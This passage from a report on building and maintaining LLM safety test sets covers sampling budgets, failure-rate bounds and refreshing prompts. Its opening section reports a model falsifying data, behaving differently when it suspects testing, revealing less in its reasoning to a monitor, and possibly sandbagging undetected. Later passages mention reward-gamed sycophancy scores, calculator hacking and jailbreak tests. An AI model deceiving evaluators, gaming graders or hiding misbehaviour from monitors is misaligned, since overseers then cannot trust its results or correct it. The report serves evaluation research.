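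The suspicion of being tested also makes favourable results harder to interpret. Astra mentioned being in an evaluation in its written reasoning in 9.6% of the simulated Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one scenario, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests at a high reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

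The monitor may be a bigger problem. It judged the Codex tasks from the model's written reasoning, and according to the same system card, Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there. Flags could therefore have fallen partly because Astra's reasoning reveals less. The news site Transformer highlighted OpenAI's related admission in the card that if Astra deliberately underperformed on a test and hid it, the company "would likely be unable to catch it".

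This objection applies less to the targeted tests where a grader can see from the model's commands whether it attacked a forbidden service. Regrading the simulated sessions from actions alone would show how much of the improvement remains, at least for misbehaviour that leaves a visible trace. Grading Astra's real sessions the same way would then show whether the simulation predicted them.

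## Dividing a fixed budget and keeping the set useful over time

OpenAI could afford to run both targeted tests and tens of thousands of simulated tasks on GPT-6 Astra. A tester with less money has to decide how many prompts to use for each kind of test. The example plan below assumes a budget of 4,000 unrelated prompts, one answer to each, and a reliable grader. The right numbers depend on the product and the harm its failures cause.

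| Part of the set | Prompts | What no failures would show, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Messages drawn at random from use | 1,500 | The failure rate in use is below 0.20% |
| Plain high-risk prompts, 400 in each of five categories | 2,000 | The failure rate in each category is below 0.75% |
| Prompts that fill the coverage grid | 500 | Almost nothing about any single cell |

The bounds follow from the rule of three. The bound for high-risk categories holds only if the 400 prompts resemble what people ask, so the dosing category should contain parents' ordinary questions.

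The 500 grid prompts are too few to measure performance in any one cell, but a failure among them is worth following up, perhaps with 30 more prompts of the same kind.

A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts in every high-risk category has only a 14% chance of passing all 2,000, so the tester should decide in advance how many failures to accept. One failure in 400 raises the upper bound on a category's failure rate to about 1.2%, and three raise it to about 1.9%. If the standard is a failure rate below 2% in every category, the tester can allow three failures in each, and the same model will pass more than 99% of the time.

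### All random or all targeted

If 0.5% of messages are high-risk, a random sample of 4,000 will include about 20 of them, or about four in each of five equally common categories. A model that fails on none of the 20 could still have a true failure rate as high as 14% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit), and for a category with only four messages that limit is 53%.

| Set of 4,000 prompts | Bound on the rate in use | Bound for each high-risk category |
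|---|---|---|
| All random | 0.075% | About 53% |
| The mixed plan | 0.20% | 0.75% |
| All high-risk | None | 0.37% |

Compared with the all-random set, the mixed plan makes the bound on overall use less than three times looser and the bound for each category about 70 times tighter. That is a good trade for testing a chatbot that answers dosing questions, but a poor one for a tester who only wants to predict the total number of failures, because the best allocation for that purpose usually includes far fewer high-risk prompts.

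The all-high-risk set halves the category bounds but gives up any bound on overall use.

### Changing the split to suit the decision

The mixed plan is a compromise for a tester who expects several kinds of question. Someone with a single purpose can do better. These splits are also illustrative:

| Purpose | Random from use | Plain high-risk | Grid | Targeted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to release a model | 800 | 3,000 | 200 | 0 |
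| Compare two models | 500 | 1,000 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Search for faults | 500 | 0 | 500 | 3,000 |

For a release decision, 600 prompts per high-risk category bring each bound down to 0.50%, but the smaller random sample raises the bound on overall use to 0.37%. A company with logs can avoid that loss by simulating ordinary use cheaply with an automated grader and keeping its experts' time for the high-risk answers.

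When the goal is to compare two models, most of the budget goes to probes, because models that fail on about 0.1% of ordinary messages would produce only one or two failures each on 1,500 random prompts. With 500 probes in each of five categories, the tester has a good chance of detecting a drop in failure rate from 10% to 5% in any one category, before correcting for testing all five. The 1,000 plain high-risk prompts help check whether an improvement on the probes carries over to ordinary questions.

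A search for faults should run in stages. The tester runs the random and grid prompts first, then puts about 30 probes into each place that looks suspicious. If the failure rate there is 10%, 30 probes will produce at least one failure about 96% of the time. The 3,000 probes are enough for 100 such places, and the tester can stop early in any place where a failure reproduces.

### What official guidance recommends

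Much of the official guidance concerns choosing and running existing tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft, NIST AI 800-2, which covers defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running them, and reporting the results. The agency took comments on the draft until the end of March 2026.

In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' AI institutes, followed with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators to balance comparability, realism and cost, and to check whether a benchmark has enough varied items, still distinguishes between the best models and may have leaked into training data. It does not cover building one's own evaluations, interpreting results or measuring how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which together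 make up most of the work of estimating failure rates.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is more relevant to the builder's problem. This draft, which was open for comment until October, describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. "TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends test prompts that match the product's purpose, cover common topics and edge cases, and reflect the different ways people use the product. It suggests a minimum of 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one.

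Sets of that size are good for finding common faults early. But finding no failures in 30 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of 9.5%, and finding none in 200 with a rate of 1.5%. IMDA advises more edge cases where the risk is higher, but one of its footnotes greatly understates the number of prompts needed to find rare failures. It gives roughly 10,000 for detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. The correct number is about 92,000, and 10,000 prompts would give only a 63% chance of seeing a failure.

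The advice on pass marks is more useful. IMDA tells organisations to set them before testing and to document the evidence for any later change. It describes Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, which uses 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe answers. That mark would allow 80 unsafe answers, so a second rule requires the agency to investigate even one failure in a high-stakes category.

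For illegal content and subjects such as self-harm, IMDA sets the limit at zero failures and tells developers to fix the problem and retest until they reach it. This is a sensible way to repair a model, but if the developer retests on the same prompts, zero failures shows only that those prompts now pass. To put a bound on the failure rate, the developer would need fresh prompts from the same category.

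### A stable core and a refreshed part

A test set that never changes makes it easy to compare this year's model with last year's, but it matches current use less well over time and gives developers longer to fit their models to it. Goldfarb and colleagues at Forum AI therefore aim to keep 65% of the prompts the same from one cycle to the next and refresh the rest as the subject changes. They lock the core before each run and do not alter it in response to model performance, so a tester cannot drop the prompts on which a favoured model did badly.

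They do not justify 65% over, say, 50% or 80%, and the share need not be the same in every part of a set. Applied to the plan for 4,000 prompts, it gives 2,600 stable prompts and 1,400 new ones, which a builder might divide like this:

| Part of the set | Stable core | Refreshed each cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Random from use | 400 | 1,100 |
| High-risk | 1,800 | 200 |
| Grid | 400 | 100 |

Most of the refreshed prompts go to the random sample because it is meant to represent current use. Parents' questions about doses probably change more slowly than the news or the tasks people bring to a chatbot. The estimate of the rate in use should come from the new messages, with the 400 older ones kept only for comparing models. With no failures in the 1,100 new messages, the bound is 0.27%, slightly looser than the 0.20% from a full new sample.

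The 200 new high-risk prompts can show whether developers have fitted a model to the core. Suppose a model fails on 18 of the 1,800 core prompts (1%) and 8 of the 200 new ones (4%). If the two groups were equally difficult, the failure rate on the new prompts would exceed the core rate by at least this much by chance about three times in a thousand.

New prompts may simply be harder, though. To rule that out, the builder can collect more prompts than needed at the start, choose at random which ones to hold back, and release some of them in each cycle. The reserve is then as difficult as the core on average, but it also becomes just as dated, so prompts about recent events still have to be new.

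Reference answers can also go out of date. A correct answer about a voting deadline may be wrong after the law changes, so Commey recommends reviewing the answers periodically, keeping every change under version control and rotating out prompts that may have entered training data. If a builder changes the grading instructions or the grader, new scores are no longer comparable with old ones. Saving every model's answers solves much of this problem, because the old answers can then be rescored with the new setup.

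The core also has to be large enough to show a change. Commey's rough guide is 400 to 600 cases per model to detect a five-point difference in pass rate. That is about right when models pass around 90% of the time. When they pass around half the time, it takes closer to 1,600 cases per model, or fewer if both models answer the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones.

### Secret prompts and outside scrutiny

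Forum AI publishes its standards and how it validated its graders, but not its prompts. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that if the prompts were public, companies would optimise for them without improving more generally. This is a real concern for high-risk categories, where a developer could train a model on 400 known questions without improving it on the rest of the category.

If a test set is secret, outsiders cannot check whether the prompts are fair, whether a few templates produced most of them or whether the reference answers are right. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that AI companies cannot credibly grade their own products. Readers of a secret test's results have to trust the organisation that wrote it, much as they would have to trust a company that graded itself.

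The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mentions the option of withholding only the answers, which is a weaker form of protection. It helps with exam questions, because a developer would still have to work out the answers, but it does little for requests that a model should refuse, because the right behaviour is obvious from the prompt.

A public body can hold the prompts instead. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme, launched in July 2026, tests models on data that developers have not seen. According to Defense One (2026), participation is voluntary and the data are not meant for training. The programme starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it does not yet test chatbot conversations. The same arrangement would suit chatbots if independent experts could inspect the prompts in confidence.

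A private tester can publish the number of prompts in each cell, the source of each group and the prompts it has retired without revealing the live set. It can also publish a digital fingerprint of the locked core before a run, to prove later that nobody changed the core after seeing the results. If it sends prompts through a company's own service, the company can see them, so the tester needs an agreement that the company will not train on them.

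### Replacing a saturated set

A test set is saturated when models score so well that it no longer separates them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this happened to the company's Standard evaluation, which tested whether models produced forbidden content. Recent models' scores were close to perfect, so the evaluation could no longer show small changes in safety. OpenAI introduced the harder Production Benchmarks, with longer conversations, and announced that it would soon stop publishing the older set.

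The harder set did show differences between models. GPT-5's main chat model was significantly better than GPT-4o at avoiding help with wrongdoing, but significantly worse on threatening hate and on sexual exploitation. OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual content low in severity.

But the change also meant that new scores were not comparable with earlier ones. GPT-5.5 Instant later scored between 70% and 96% on five categories of the new benchmarks. Because the prompts had become harder, someone who compared those figures with the near-perfect scores on the old set might wrongly conclude that OpenAI's models had become less safe.

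Developers sometimes change the unit of measurement as well. By March 2026, OpenAI had added simulated conversations about mental health and counted violations in every reply, whereas its standard tests had graded only the last one. It had also replaced its test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. GPT-5's reasoning model had scored between 99.5% and 99.9% on the old test. In the new one, attackers adapt over several turns, and the score measures how well the model resists in the worst case. GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-5.1 on the new test, a difference that might not have shown up on a test where both scored near 100%.

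A tester can link an old set to a new one with an overlapping run, which gives both sets to the same models in the same period and with the same grader. OpenAI did part of this in the GPT-5 report by publishing results on both sets for the same models. It also warns that its figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from those published at launch. A tester should therefore rerun the old model on both sets instead of copying its score from an earlier report.

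Suppose the old model fails on 1% of the old prompts and 10% of the new ones. The odds of failure are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, so the new set multiplies them by 11. If the next model fails on 5% of the new set, its odds are 1 to 19. Dividing by 11 gives 1 to 209, or a predicted failure rate of about 0.48% on the old set. The tester can then extend the old series of failure rates without running the old set again.

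This calculation assumes that the new set is harder by the same factor for every model, which may be false if a developer has trained on one of the sets. It also becomes unreliable once models rarely fail on the old set. If the 1% came from 5 failures in 500 prompts, the factor of 11 could plausibly be from about 5 to 34, even if the result on the new set were exact. The overlap should therefore include several models and begin while they still fail often enough on the old set for their failure rates to be measured.

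Keeping some old prompts in the new set strengthens the link between the two sets. The statistical models that NIST describes in its February 2026 report can estimate each prompt's difficulty. If the sets share some prompts, or if some of the same language models were tested on both, the tester can use these estimates to place old and new prompts on one scale instead of relying on two averages.

High scores are not a reason to replace the random sample of messages from use. If a model passes all 1,500 messages, that is a valid result, and switching to harder messages would make the sample useless for estimating how often the model fails in use. Only the parts of the test set used to compare models or find faults need to become harder.

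### Signs that the balance has gone wrong

The best check on a test set is whether its scores rise and fall with failures in real use. OpenAI reports a case where they did. On a fixed set of prompts meant to elicit sycophancy, meaning flattery or too-ready agreement, GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, 64% lower than GPT-4o's 0.145. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI had used a similar sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model might have learned only to score well with the grader. The comparable fall in live use is some evidence against that, although it would be stronger if people had judged the live replies.

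Several patterns should prompt a tester to look again at the set:

- **Scores rise but failures in use do not.** This happened with GPT-5.4 and requests for help with non-violent wrongdoing. The set then needs fresh prompts from the category, including plain ones.
- **New failures fall outside the grid.** GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, for example, would not have fitted a grid of subjects and task types. If users keep reporting problems that no label describes, the grid needs a new dimension.
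- **The model does much better on the core than on comparable new prompts.** The core may have leaked, or developers may have tuned the model to it.
- **Past failures take up a growing share of the set.** Commey recommends adding cases similar to each production failure and recording where every case came from. Without that record, a set that began as a sample of use can slowly turn into a collection of old bugs, and nobody will know what its average means.
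- **Someone adds or removes prompts after seeing the results.** Suppose a model fails on 4 of 400 dosing questions, and the tester adds 20 variants of those four, all of which fail. The measured rate rises from 1% to 5.7% although the model has not changed. The variants are useful for repair, but they belong with the targeted probes, where they cannot affect the estimate.

Removing a test can look suspicious even when it is justified. In its GPT-5.4 report, OpenAI described substantially worse results on two tests of whether a monitor could detect problems from a model's written reasoning. After reading examples, OpenAI concluded that mismatched grading probably explained much of the decline, and decided to leave both tests out of future reports until it had better versions. It disclosed the decision and its reasons, which many testers would not. But outsiders cannot tell how much of the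 decline was real unless OpenAI regrades the old answers when the repaired tests are ready.
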